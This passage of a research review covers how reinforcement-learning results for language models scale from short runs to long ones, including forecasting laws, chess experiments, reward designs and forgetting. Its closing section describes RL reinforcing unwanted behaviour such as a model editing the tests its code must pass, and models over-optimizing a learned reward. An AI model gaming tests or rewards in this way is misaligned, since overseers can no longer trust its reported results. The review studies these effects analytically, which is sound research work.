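| No limit on size | 0.152 | 30% |

Larger models start with fewer errors and remove a larger share of them for each tenfold increase in compute, but the advantage grows slowly beyond 32 billion parameters.

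Tan and colleagues also trained Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the same formula fitted them. But the maximum slope against compute was only 0.07 to 0.09, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 for Qwen, so a forecast for a large Llama model based on small Qwen models would have been far too optimistic.

Of the two largest Qwen models, the 32-billion-parameter one was ahead at first when compared at equal compute, because it processes more than twice as many tokens for the same compute. The 72-billion-parameter model later overtook it, and the base versions finished at 54% for the smaller model and 61% for the larger on the held-out problems. A researcher choosing a size from the early scores would have chosen the wrong one for a longer run.

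### What the forecast for 72 billion parameters tested

Tan and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to models of up to 32 billion parameters and predicting the slope for models of 72 billion. The prediction was good. For the instruction-tuned model, the slope is 0.103 both when calculated from the published values and in a separate set of fits based on the early steps of training. For the base model, it is 0.122 from the published values and 0.114 from the separate fits.

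The two sets of fits agree less well on the maximum slope. For the instruction-tuned models, the estimates are 0.144 and 0.128. The formula is reliable near the measured sizes but less reliable at its limit, as with the ceilings of training curves.

The test also covered only the slope. There is no formula for E(N), so the height of the large model's line cannot be predicted from the small models. The fits have an R² above 0.99, but each R² appears to be calculated over all sizes together. After training, the smallest base model solves 7% of the problems and the largest 61%, and a formula that gives each size its own height would account for most of that variation even if its slopes were inaccurate.

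These runs were also short. If the batch size of 512 counts problems, one pass over 50,000 problems takes only about 100 steps. Over that range, the straight line has a rival that levels off. In an appendix, Tan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the same experiments:

$$L = F(N) + \frac{\lambda(N)}{1 + (D/D_0)^{\beta}}$$

Here D is the number of training problems used so far, and λ(N) is the most that RL can reduce the loss of a model of size N. F(N) is the error that remains however long training lasts, and it shrinks as models get larger. D₀ is the number of problems after which the model has made half its gain. The curve closely matched the rest of each run when fitted to the first 30%.

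In this version, λ rises from 0.07 at 3 billion parameters to 0.33 at 32 billion, and is 0.31 at 72 billion. D₀ lies between 3,600 and 5,900 problems for all five sizes from 3 to 72 billion, with no clear trend. At 512 problems per step, each model would have made half its gain within about 12 steps. Much of the gain described by the law may therefore be the early kind, which comes from formatting and from switching to a better method. The experiments are good evidence that this early phase is similar at different sizes, but they provide little evidence about training at step 5,000.

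### Repeating the same problems

Long runs usually go through their problems many times, so Tan and colleagues tested how repetition affects test loss. They kept the total number of problems processed the same but drew them from smaller and smaller subsets. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did not significantly raise final test loss, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting.

Because the total number of problems shown, counting repeats, was fixed, more repetition meant fewer distinct problems. If the total was about 50,000, 25 repetitions correspond to 2,000 distinct problems and 100 repetitions to 500. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model overfitted because it saw each problem too often or because it saw too few different ones. Repetition also changed the order of the problems, since each pass ran from easy to hard and a model that saw its problems 25 times went through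 that sequence 25 times.

The largest ScaleRL run repeated its problems about 18 times, which is within the range that did no harm here. But it used far more distinct problems and trained for much longer, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

### A larger model with the ScaleRL recipe

Khatri and colleagues compared model sizes over much longer training. Their larger model, Llama-4 Scout, is a mixture-of-experts model, which has 16 alternative versions of some layers, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. It has 17 billion active parameters. The sigmoid law fitted Scout's 7,100-step run about as well as it fitted the 8-billion-parameter model's run. Scout's ceiling was much higher, and it passed the smaller model's score with about a sixth of the RL compute.

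That fraction probably overstates the benefit of size. The 100,000 GPU-hour run on the smaller model used a large batch, which slowed its early progress. Scout reached about 0.64 after some 17,000 GPU-hours, if the fraction compares it with the end of that run. The smaller model with its standard batch had already reached about 0.60 by 16,000 GPU-hours, so Scout's lead at similar compute was about four points.

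The figure also leaves out pretraining, which takes far more compute for the larger model. The two models differ in design and pretraining as well as size. The Scout run shows that a curve can keep its shape in a larger model over thousands of steps, but two models are too few to measure how the ceiling depends on size.

### Chess models trained from scratch

To separate the effects of size and pretraining, researchers need many models whose whole training they control. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026) describes such an experiment with chess. The models have between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and they are trained in three stages:

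1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The full collection has 54 billion tokens.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to write out several possible continuations of a position before choosing one. These reasoning traces consist only of chess moves.
3. In RL, it solves chess puzzles with GRPO. It earns a reward of 1 if every move matches the solution and 0 otherwise.

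The researchers ran RL on 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. They then fitted a law that connects all three stages of the calculation, from pretraining loss to RL compute to reward:

$$R = f(L_{\text{pt}}) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

R is the share of puzzles solved on one attempt, L_pt is the model's error in predicting moves after pretraining, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL is the RL compute. C_ref is a fixed reference level of 10²⁰ FLOPs. The function f gives the reward at that level, and g gives the reward added by each tenfold increase in RL compute.

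The fitted f is

$$f(L_{\text{pt}}) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85\,L_{\text{pt}}}$$

so each fall of 0.054 in the pretraining loss doubles the part of the reward above 0.031. The slope g rises in a straight line with the logarithms of T and N. Ten times as many pretraining tokens add about 1.7 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, while ten times as many parameters add between 0.4 and 1.4 points. Two models that differ tenfold in pretraining tokens therefore move a further 3.4 points apart if both get a hundred times more RL compute.

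Pretraining loss predicted scores better late in RL than early. Its rank correlation with scores was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs of RL compute and 0.99 at 10²⁰. A short run therefore predicts slightly imperfectly which starting model will end up best, and in this case pretraining loss predicted it better.

The effect of RL on pass@16, however, varied with model size. In the 20-million-parameter model, pass@16 improved sharply at the start of RL and then rose more slowly. In the three larger models, it stayed nearly flat or got slightly worse, and more pretraining often raised it more than additional RL did. Someone who had studied only the smallest model would have concluded that RL widens the range of puzzles a model can solve.

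### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

The law can also be used to plan a whole training program. For a model with N parameters, pretraining takes about 6N operations per token. RL takes about 10N: 2N to write the answer, 2N to run the reference policy and 6N to update the weights. For each total budget, the researchers compared about 400 ways of dividing it and kept the one with the highest predicted reward.

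The best share of compute for RL grew with the budget, from about 20% at budgets where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% at budgets where the 680-million-parameter model was. With little compute, pretraining matters more, because RL gains little from a weak starting point. With more, pretraining brings diminishing returns, and RL becomes the better use of additional compute. A range of other splits would do almost as well, but the whole range shifts towards RL as the budget grows.

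For comparison, Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. This does not show that DeepSeek should have spent several times more on RL, because the balance between the two stages depends directly on how quickly the loss falls with more pretraining data, which differs between chess and language. In the chess models, ten times as much data shrank the part of the loss that depends on data by a factor of 4.8. With the exponent usually cited for language, the factor is 1.9.

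### Why most of the chess runs had no measurable ceiling

The chess runs lasted 1,000 to 5,000 steps, which is long for published research, but only those with the 20-million-parameter model were long enough to level off. The researchers estimate that finding a ceiling for the larger models would have taken about ten times as much RL compute per run, so their law is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, without a ceiling.

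The number of steps is a poor measure of training length here because the models are so small. Training a 50-million-parameter model for 2,000 steps took about 160 GPU-hours, which is less than a day on the eight GPUs used. A run can have thousands of updates and still end while performance is rising.

In the ten runs with the smallest model, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. They were higher after better pretraining, and pretraining loss accounted for 90% of their variation. This suggests that a ceiling depends heavily on the starting model as well as on the RL method, but the relationship with pretraining loss was measured at only one model size.

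The researchers also tested the law on model sizes it was not fitted to. For each size, they left out all runs of that size, refitted everything, including the law for pretraining loss, and predicted the missing runs. The typical error was 1.3 points for 20 million parameters, 1.6 for 50 million, 1.7 for 200 million and 4.8 for 680 million. Predicting the largest model from the smaller ones was by far the least accurate, and it is the case that matters in practice. The largest model was only 3.4 times the size of the next one, while a developer who goes from 8 billion to several hundred billion parameters makes a much bigger jump.

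### How far chess can speak for language models

A clean law is more likely in chess than in ordinary language tasks because each puzzle has a single correct solution, answers can be checked exactly, and solving the puzzles requires no knowledge of the world. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* therefore presents its numbers as a description of how the training stages interact in a controlled setting, not as forecasts for language models.

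It includes one check with text. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model mainly on mathematical text and saved 14 copies at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each copy on worked solutions and then applied RL on 24,900 mathematics problems. As in chess, copies with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and copies with more pretraining improved faster. This supports the part of the law about pretraining but does not test the part about model size, because all 14 copies had the same number of parameters.

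### Reward designs for a travel-planning agent

A developer cannot use a law for the shape of the curve to choose a method. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared methods at three model sizes. The task was TravelPlanner, in which a model uses six tools to search for flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary. A plan succeeds only if it satisfies every common-sense rule and every request from the user, such as a budget.

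They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 1,198 successful examples from a stronger model. They then trained each with GRPO on 1,000 travel requests, using four different rewards:

- The dense reward gives credit for each rule satisfied, for each complete category of rules and for overall success.
- The semi-sparse reward gives credit only for complete categories and overall success.
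- The sparse reward gives credit only for overall success.
- The staged reward starts as the dense reward and changes to the sparse one during training.

The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test requests that ended in a successful plan.

| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | **62.8** |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
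| Sparse | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Staged | **34.9** | **49.9** | 57.0 |

The staged reward was the best for the two smaller models and the worst for the largest. Wu and colleagues explain that small models need guidance early to learn which steps in a long plan led to success, while a stronger model can use detailed feedback throughout and gains nothing when the reward changes.

The evidence for this explanation is stronger for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the smaller ones. With 1,000 test requests, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The staged reward led the next best by 1.1 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.7 at 3 billion, which could easily be chance. Its deficit of 5.8 points at 7 billion is harder to dismiss as chance. The smallest model also did about as well with the sparse reward as with the dense one, which would be unexpected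 if a lack of guidance had been holding it back.

The results from small models gave little reason to prefer any of the four rewards, and the best one for a small model may be a poor choice for a larger one. All four brought large gains at every size, so the finding that RL helps on this task held across sizes much better than the ranking of the rewards did.

### Algorithms that help only the smallest model

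Wu and colleagues found a clearer reversal when they compared algorithms. Their version of DAPO discards groups of attempts that all receive the same reward. ARPO starts additional attempts from points where the model is uncertain about what to do next. Both are meant to help the model find successful plans.

| Algorithm | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | GPU-hours at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
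| GRPO | 30.1 | **48.2** | **62.8** | 368 |
| DAPO | 36.9 | 45.6 | 58.4 | 390 |
| ARPO | **37.5** | 47.5 | 58.3 | 547 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, ARPO beat GRPO by 7.4 points, more than three standard errors. At 3 billion the advantage disappeared, and at 7 billion GRPO led by more than 4 points at a lower cost. The 7-billion-parameter models used the dense reward and the smaller ones used the semi-sparse reward, so the change of reward may explain part of GRPO's lead at 7 billion, but it can't explain why ARPO's advantage disappeared between 1.5 and 3 billion.

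A plausible reason is that a stronger model succeeds often enough without help. Before RL, the smallest model completed 6.9% of its plans. If all requests were equally hard, 56% of its groups of eight attempts would contain no successful plan, compared with 17% for the largest model. A method that mainly addresses a shortage of successful plans helps less when successes are more common.

If that is the reason, longer training could have a similar effect to greater model size, since it also raises the success rate. The experiments can't test this because, judging by the reported times, each GRPO run lasted only about 150 steps. They show that rankings depend on model size in short runs, but not whether the same rankings would hold over thousands of steps. Wu and colleagues also say they don't know how their advice applies to models much larger than 7 billion parameters.

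The best settings for a single algorithm can also depend on the model. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, the best group size differed among three base models of similar size, so model properties other than size can also change a ranking. Tan and colleagues varied group size only in their 7-billion-parameter models, where small groups were better with little compute and large groups were better with more.

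The chess experiments give another example, from the stage before RL. Fine-tuning on solutions without reasoning traces raised pass@16 in the models with 20 and 50 million parameters. In the models with 200 and 680 million, that gain was smaller, and fine-tuning with the traces gave the highest pass@16. The researchers used traces at every size, but they would have had less reason to do so if they had tested only the smallest models.

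### Two model sizes that change places twice

Reversals of this kind also occur outside language models, where researchers can do many more runs. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind study from October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. They fitted laws for the best batch size, learning rate and model size, and for the resulting performance, then tested those laws with 10 and 100 times more compute.

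The average game score was hard to predict, because a game's points do not track progress evenly. Zheng and colleagues therefore borrowed the Elo rating from chess. They had every trained network play the same set of levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated ratings from the wins. The rating rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$\text{Elo} = d\,\log_{10} C + a$$

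In Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added 224 points. With 100 times more compute than the largest runs used for the fit, the forecasts for both games were about 80 points too high, an error of about 11 percentage points in win rate. The best model size in Craftax grew roughly in proportion to compute^0.43, so it was about 2.7 times as large with ten times the compute. At ten times the compute, this law's prediction of the best size was off by only 3%.

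But one comparison in Craftax did not follow the overall trend. A larger network beat a smaller one with a budget of 10¹⁴ FLOPs, fell behind it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and led again at 10¹⁵.

Zheng and colleagues think the cause is the game's reward structure. A player earns rewards for defeating enemies and larger rewards for entering a dungeon, which is harder to learn. The networks learned to fight first. When they discovered the dungeon, they stopped fighting, although fighting would still have earned them points. Replacing one skill with another takes no additional capacity, so the smaller network did better because it saw more of the game for the same compute. Later, the larger network's capacity mattered again. The networks' success rates at fighting and at entering the dungeon changed at compute budgets that roughly fit this explanation, but Zheng and colleagues did not test it by changing the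 rules of the game.

They conclude that the best size in Craftax does not follow a single law throughout training, and they doubt that every environment has such a law. They left out the 10¹⁴ budget when fitting batch size and learning rate for Craftax because it broke the trend. Someone with data only from around that budget could not have known which points were the exception.

These networks had no pretraining, and they learned with an older algorithm than the ones used on language models, so the exact pattern may not carry over. But the condition that produced it is common. Many long RL runs on language models mix mathematics, code, puzzles and other tasks that become learnable at different times, and progress on one task can reduce performance on another. In such a run, which of two model sizes performs better could change more than once, and a comparison long enough to show one reversal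 could still stop before the next.

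## What a short run shows about performance outside its training problems

Training on one task can reduce performance on another, so it matters how far a gain reaches beyond the problems that produced it. Researchers measure this at three distances from the training problems:

- Held-out problems come from the same source as the training problems.
- Other tests in the same subject come from a different source, such as AIME for a model trained on another collection of mathematics problems.
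- Tests in other subjects cover different skills, such as programming or instruction following for a model trained only on mathematics.

The same test can be closer to one model's training problems than to another's. MATH-500 is a held-out set for a model trained on the rest of the MATH collection, but it is an outside test for the ScaleRL models, which trained on Polaris-53K.

### Why the predictable curves use held-out problems

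The best forecasts of RL training all concern held-out data from the training distribution. Cheng and colleagues point out that Khatri's group and Tan's group both tested their extrapolations only on such data. Khatri and colleagues did so deliberately, following the practice in pretraining research, and they suggest that downstream benchmarks may be the wrong measure for studying predictable scaling.

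Held-out problems have about the same mix of topics and difficulty as the training problems, so progress in training should carry over steadily to them. There are also many of them, so their scores are much less noisy than scores on AIME's 30 questions. An outside test has a different mix of difficulty, so its scores may still be rising steeply when the held-out curve levels off, or may have stopped rising long before.

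Held-out scores can level off while the training reward keeps rising. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 20 passes over the MATH training set. Training and MATH-500 scores both improved over the first five passes. After that, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while pass@1 on MATH-500 stayed at around 72%. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that standard GRPO reached much higher training rewards than a variant that periodically simplifies the weight changes, but the advantage did not carry over to the test set.

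### Small batches in ScaleRL

In ScaleRL's small-batch runs, scores on downstream benchmarks stalled while held-out scores kept rising, so a researcher who watched only the held-out scores would have missed the stall.

The run with 2,048 answers per step scored higher on downstream tests throughout than the run with 768, although its fitted held-out curve stays lower until roughly 38,000 GPU-hours. The downstream lead may have been measured at equal numbers of steps, and each step of the larger-batch run used 2.7 times as many answers. If the lead also holds at equal compute, an early downstream comparison would have favored the better batch size, while an early held-out comparison would have favored the worse one.

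Khatri and colleagues list four choices that seemed to help generalization:

- larger batches
- fewer answers cut off at the length limit
- a larger budget for answer length
- a larger model

The paper also says that held-out and downstream scores were generally correlated, and that a full study of generalization was beyond its scope. The larger batch, the longer answers and the larger model improved downstream scores, but they also raised the held-out ceiling, by 0.10 for the larger model. The downstream improvements may therefore come simply from better performance on the training task. To show that a choice helps generalization in particular, one would need to compare downstream scores between runs with equal held-out scores.

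The batch-size result comes closest to such a comparison. Fewer cut-off answers do not explain it, because the larger batch had slightly more of them, at times close to 7%, while the standard runs stayed below 5% for most of training.

### The same mathematics training on Qwen and Gemma

At the third distance, even the direction of the effect is hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems for 200 steps, then tested both on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. On eight of them, one model's score rose and the other's fell, though some of those changes were under a point. The table gives selected scores, in percent, before and after training.

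| Test | Skill | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests | Programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA | Questions about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
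| IFEval | Following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval | Spotting false answers | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

Some of these differences could be chance. The ToolUse scores are consistent with a test of 97 prompts. With that many prompts, each change has a standard error of six or seven points if the two sets of answers are independent, so neither model's change on that test is clearly real.

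Qwen and Gemma both got worse on four tests: one of following instructions, one of spotting false answers and two of refusing harmful requests. Qwen lost about 7 points on average across these tests, and Gemma lost about 1. On four mathematics tests, Qwen gained about 12 points on average and Gemma gained about 2. So Gemma may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

A lower score can have different causes. In one ToolUse problem, the untrained Qwen model made a single correct request for facts about axolotls. The trained model made the same request but failed to stop there. It simulated the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong. On a HaluEval question, by contrast, the trained model accepted a false claim about which of two magazines was older, although the background text dated one of them to the 1840s.

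Transfer also varied with the training problems. With 5,000 coding problems added to the training set, Qwen scored 30.2% on CodeContests instead of 23.6%, and 46.2% on AIME 2024 instead of 33.1%. Its IFEval score fell a little further, to 56.7%. Each mixture had only one run, so part of these differences may be due to chance.

The weaker forecasts for coding and planning are consistent with this. Even up to step 200, the fitted curves matched scores on LiveCodeBench and ACPBench less closely than scores on the mathematics tests. The average over all five tests was smoother than the scores on some individual tests, so a forecast can be accurate for the average and still be poor for a single subject.

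### Transfer through shared strategies

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results with their theory of strategy choice. According to the theory, when training makes a strategy more likely on the training problems, it also makes the strategy more likely on other problems that the model represents similarly, whether or not the strategy works there.

For two strategies, their result can be written in terms of odds, the probability of one divided by the probability of the other:

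$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}}(x') = \text{odds}_{\text{before}}(x') \times \prod_i r_i^{\,c_i}$$

Here x′ is a new problem, r_i is the factor by which training changed the odds on training problem i, and c_i measures how similar the model's representations of x′ and problem i are.

Suppose a model trains on a single problem, which it can try to solve with algebra or by checking every case, and only algebra works. Before training, it uses each method half the time. After some training, it uses algebra 90% of the time, so the odds of it using algebra have risen from 1 to 9. Now take a new puzzle with a similarity of 0.5 to the training problem, on which the model used algebra 40% of the time before training. The odds on the puzzle are multiplied by 9^0.5 = 3, which raises the share of algebra to 67%. The success rate on the puzzle therefore rises from 40% to 67% if only algebra solves it, but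 falls from 60% to 33% if only checking every case does.

If training continues until the model uses algebra 99% of the time, the success rate on a puzzle that needs case-checking falls to 13%. Gaining the last nine points on the training problem lowers the success rate on the puzzle by 20 points. A short run can therefore correctly show that the model forgets but understate how much.

With many training problems, even the direction of transfer may change. The model learns easy problems first, so early transfer mostly reflects the strategies that solve them. Other strategies may work better on harder problems, and learning those later may shift the odds back. The formula allows this reversal, but the experiments did not test for it.

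This account also allows two base models to move in opposite directions, because they start with different preferences and represent problems differently. This flexibility is a weakness, because unless someone measures the similarities beforehand, the theory can explain either a gain or a loss on almost any test. Cheng and colleagues present their benchmark results as compatible with the theory rather than as results predicted from it in advance.

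### Nearly the same recipe, with different transfer

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a major source of the belief that RL on mathematics improves other skills. The team compared more than 20 released models and found that those trained with RL kept or improved their other abilities more often than those trained by imitating worked solutions. The team then trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on 47,000 mathematics problems. The RL version improved on nearly every test, while the imitation versions lost many points on tests that need little reasoning.

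The RL result comes from a single checkpoint at step 140. Cheng and colleagues later trained the same base model on problems from the same collection, with nearly identical settings, and tested it at step 200.

| Test | Huan and colleagues, before → step 140 | Cheng and colleagues, before → step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
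| MC-TACO | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 |
| CoQA | 10.0 → 28.2 | 11.8 → 53.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

Scores on IFEval and HaluEval rose in the first study and fell in the second. The shorter run scored more than 22 points higher on AIME, so the two runs are not points on one curve, and their results don't show that transfer turned into forgetting between steps 140 and 200. The tests also differed. On ACPBench, the trained models scored almost the same, but the two studies' scores for the same untrained model were 44 points apart. Planning therefore improved by 55 points in one study and 12 in the other, mostly because the studies measured the starting point differently.

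The summary measure adds to the problem. Huan and colleagues define a transferability index as

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}}$$

Their RL model has an index of 29 on tests that need little reasoning. The relative gains behind it are 182% on CoQA, 14% on HaluEval, 9% on MC-TACO and 1% on IFEval. CoQA accounts for 88% of the total because the model started at only 10% on it. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. A model of this size that scores 10% on questions about a passage is probably not answering in the expected format, so much of the apparent transfer may be the kind of early gain that comes from learning the format.

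### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Several studies find that language models forget less when trained with RL than with supervised fine-tuning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that models trained with RL on mathematics keep a more even mix of skills, although their gains outside mathematics are limited. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports less forgetting with RL across several tasks and models. It defines forgetting as the average drop in performance on other tasks between the first and last model, so its results cannot show when during training the drop happened.

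In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a predictor of forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of combinations of settings and no KL penalty, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As the RL models improved at the new task, their performance on these benchmarks barely changed, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse.

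The best predictor was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on the new task:

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Shenfeld and colleagues found that a quadratic function of K accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network, whichever training method they used, and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. RL stays close to the starting model because it learns from answers that the model already produces. When they fine-tuned the small network on labels chosen to keep K as low as possible, it forgot even less than with RL.

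A low K early in training does not guarantee a low K later. Suppose two methods both solve a problem and the starting model uses each half the time. K is 0.51 if training shifts the split to 90–10 and 1.61 if the split reaches 99–1, although the success rate has not changed. In theory, RL should end at the model closest to the start among those that solve the problem, which would keep the even split. But Cheng's group found fewer strategies per question after RL, so real runs can move further than they need to. If forgetting follows K, it could continue after scores on the training task have levelled off.

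No one has tested this in a long run of a language model. Shenfeld and colleagues made a single pass over the data in each RL run, and they used the small network partly because RL on large models "cannot easily be run to convergence". They also say the relationship is still unknown for the largest models. K gives at best the overall amount of forgetting, so a developer cannot use it to predict that planning will improve while instruction following gets worse.

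### Whether early transfer predicted late transfer

To find out whether forgetting grows as training continues, researchers have to test the model's other skills at many points during one long run. Studies that do this are hard to find, and the closest ones have conflicting results.

In the most encouraging case, *VBVR-Pro* (2026) tested a visual reasoning model every 100 steps, both on the kinds of tasks it was training on and on others. With verifiable rewards, both scores rose steadily, so the early trend on unfamiliar tasks was a good guide to the later one. The model finished at 0.377 on those tasks, compared with 0.328 after supervised fine-tuning alone. When another model judged the answers instead, the gains were smaller and soon stalled, with a temporary drop between steps 400 and 500.

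*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports misleading early results from rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first, this worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers on three benchmarks. As training continued, the reward kept rising while validation scores fell, because the majority answer was right less and less often. Rewarding correct answers does not have this particular fault, but a short comparison would have shown no advantage to it.

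Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, also used labels that the model produced itself, but trained on pairs of better and worse answers instead of using RL. They trained on logic puzzles for three rounds. Accuracy on easy puzzles rose from 62% to 71% in the first round, then to 74% and 75%. On the hardest puzzles it rose from 10% to 18%, then to 20%, and stayed there in the third round. Extrapolating from the first round would have given the right direction for the later changes but greatly overestimated their size.

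The amount of data may also matter. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, 2025) finds little forgetting and little improvement on earlier knowledge when instruction-tuned models are trained further on small amounts of data. With larger amounts, the effects are mixed, and Harmon calls for better-controlled studies. If the same holds within a run, a short experiment that finds no forgetting may have ended before much forgetting could occur.

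The checkpoint from which RL starts can also make its results misleading. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tracked models through supervised fine-tuning and then started RL from several checkpoints. Performance on problems outside the training distribution rose and then fell during fine-tuning, and RL mainly restored what the later fine-tuning had lost. A study that measured only the RL stage would have counted this recovery as new generalization.

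None of these studies follows a language model over thousands of steps while testing it on subjects absent from its training. The ScaleRL runs are long enough, but their downstream tests cover only mathematics and, for the run also trained on code, programming. It is therefore still unknown whether early transfer to other subjects predicts late transfer.

### What a short run has to report

Average scores can hide forgetting. If a model loses 50 of 1,000 questions that it used to answer correctly and gains 50 others, its score stays the same. Harmon therefore counts the two kinds of change separately. The counts need a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options both times will seem to forget 19% of the questions by luck alone. Pairing the answers also makes small changes easier to detect. If a share g of n questions goes from wrong to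 right and a similar share l goes from right to wrong, the standard error of the net change is about

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{g+l}{n}}$$

In the example with 1,000 questions, this is 1 point. It would be about 2.2 points for two unrelated sets of answers that each score near 50%.

Before a short run can support a claim about generalization, its authors should report:

- **Scores at all three distances.** These should include the untrained model and several checkpoints, all with the same test settings. A curve that is still rising or falling at the last checkpoint supports no claim about where it will end.
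- **Earlier training stages.** If supervised fine-tuning came before RL, readers need the scores from before that stage to tell new ability from recovery.
- **Questions gained and lost.** The authors should separate wrong answers from failures to stop, to finish or to use the expected format.
- **Distance from the starting model.** The KL divergence on the training task costs little to measure. Together with the number of passes over the data, it gives some idea of how much further a long run would move the model.
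- **A second base model and repeated runs.** The Qwen and Gemma results show why one model is not enough. With only one, the authors can describe how that model changed, but they have little basis for a general claim about what mathematics training does to other skills.

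## Reward-seeking and other behaviours that grow during training

Besides causing forgetting, which it doesn't reward, RL can reinforce behavior that the developer never wanted, such as editing the tests that a program has to pass. This behavior may be almost absent at step 300 and common at step 3,000. RL can reinforce it only after the model writes at least one answer that shows it, and that answer has to get a higher reward than others in its group. Further updates then gradually make such answers more frequent. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* applies similar reasoning to a model's motivations, since RL can only evaluate those that come up during exploration.

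### Over-optimization of a learned reward

Research on human feedback produced an early formula for runs that go wrong late. In this training, the reward comes from a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Its score is only a proxy for what people want, and over-optimization begins when the true reward starts to fall as the proxy score rises.

Measuring this with human judges would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues therefore let a "gold-standard" reward model stand in for the people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimized language models against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. For RL, the gold score followed

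$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. The slope of the curve is

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = a - b\log d - b$$

which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. At this peak, the gold score is b times the distance. If x is the distance as a fraction of the peak distance, the score as a fraction of its maximum is x(1 − log x), whatever the values of a and b.

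| Distance d, relative to the peak | Gold score, relative to its maximum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |

A run that stops at a quarter of the distance to the peak shows only steady improvement. DeepSeek limited RL with learned judges to hundreds of steps to stop before the peak.

In principle, researchers could predict the peak from measurements taken while the gold score is still rising. R/d falls in a straight line against log d, so two exact measurements would be enough to find a and b. But small errors in a and b can move the predicted peak a long way. If a/b is 4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 400. An estimate of 4.4, which is 10% too high, would put it at about 900. Outside a synthetic experiment, researchers also have no gold score to fit, and the proxy score may keep rising past the peak.

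*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that methods without a reward model show a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to such methods, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula.

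### When the grader is a program

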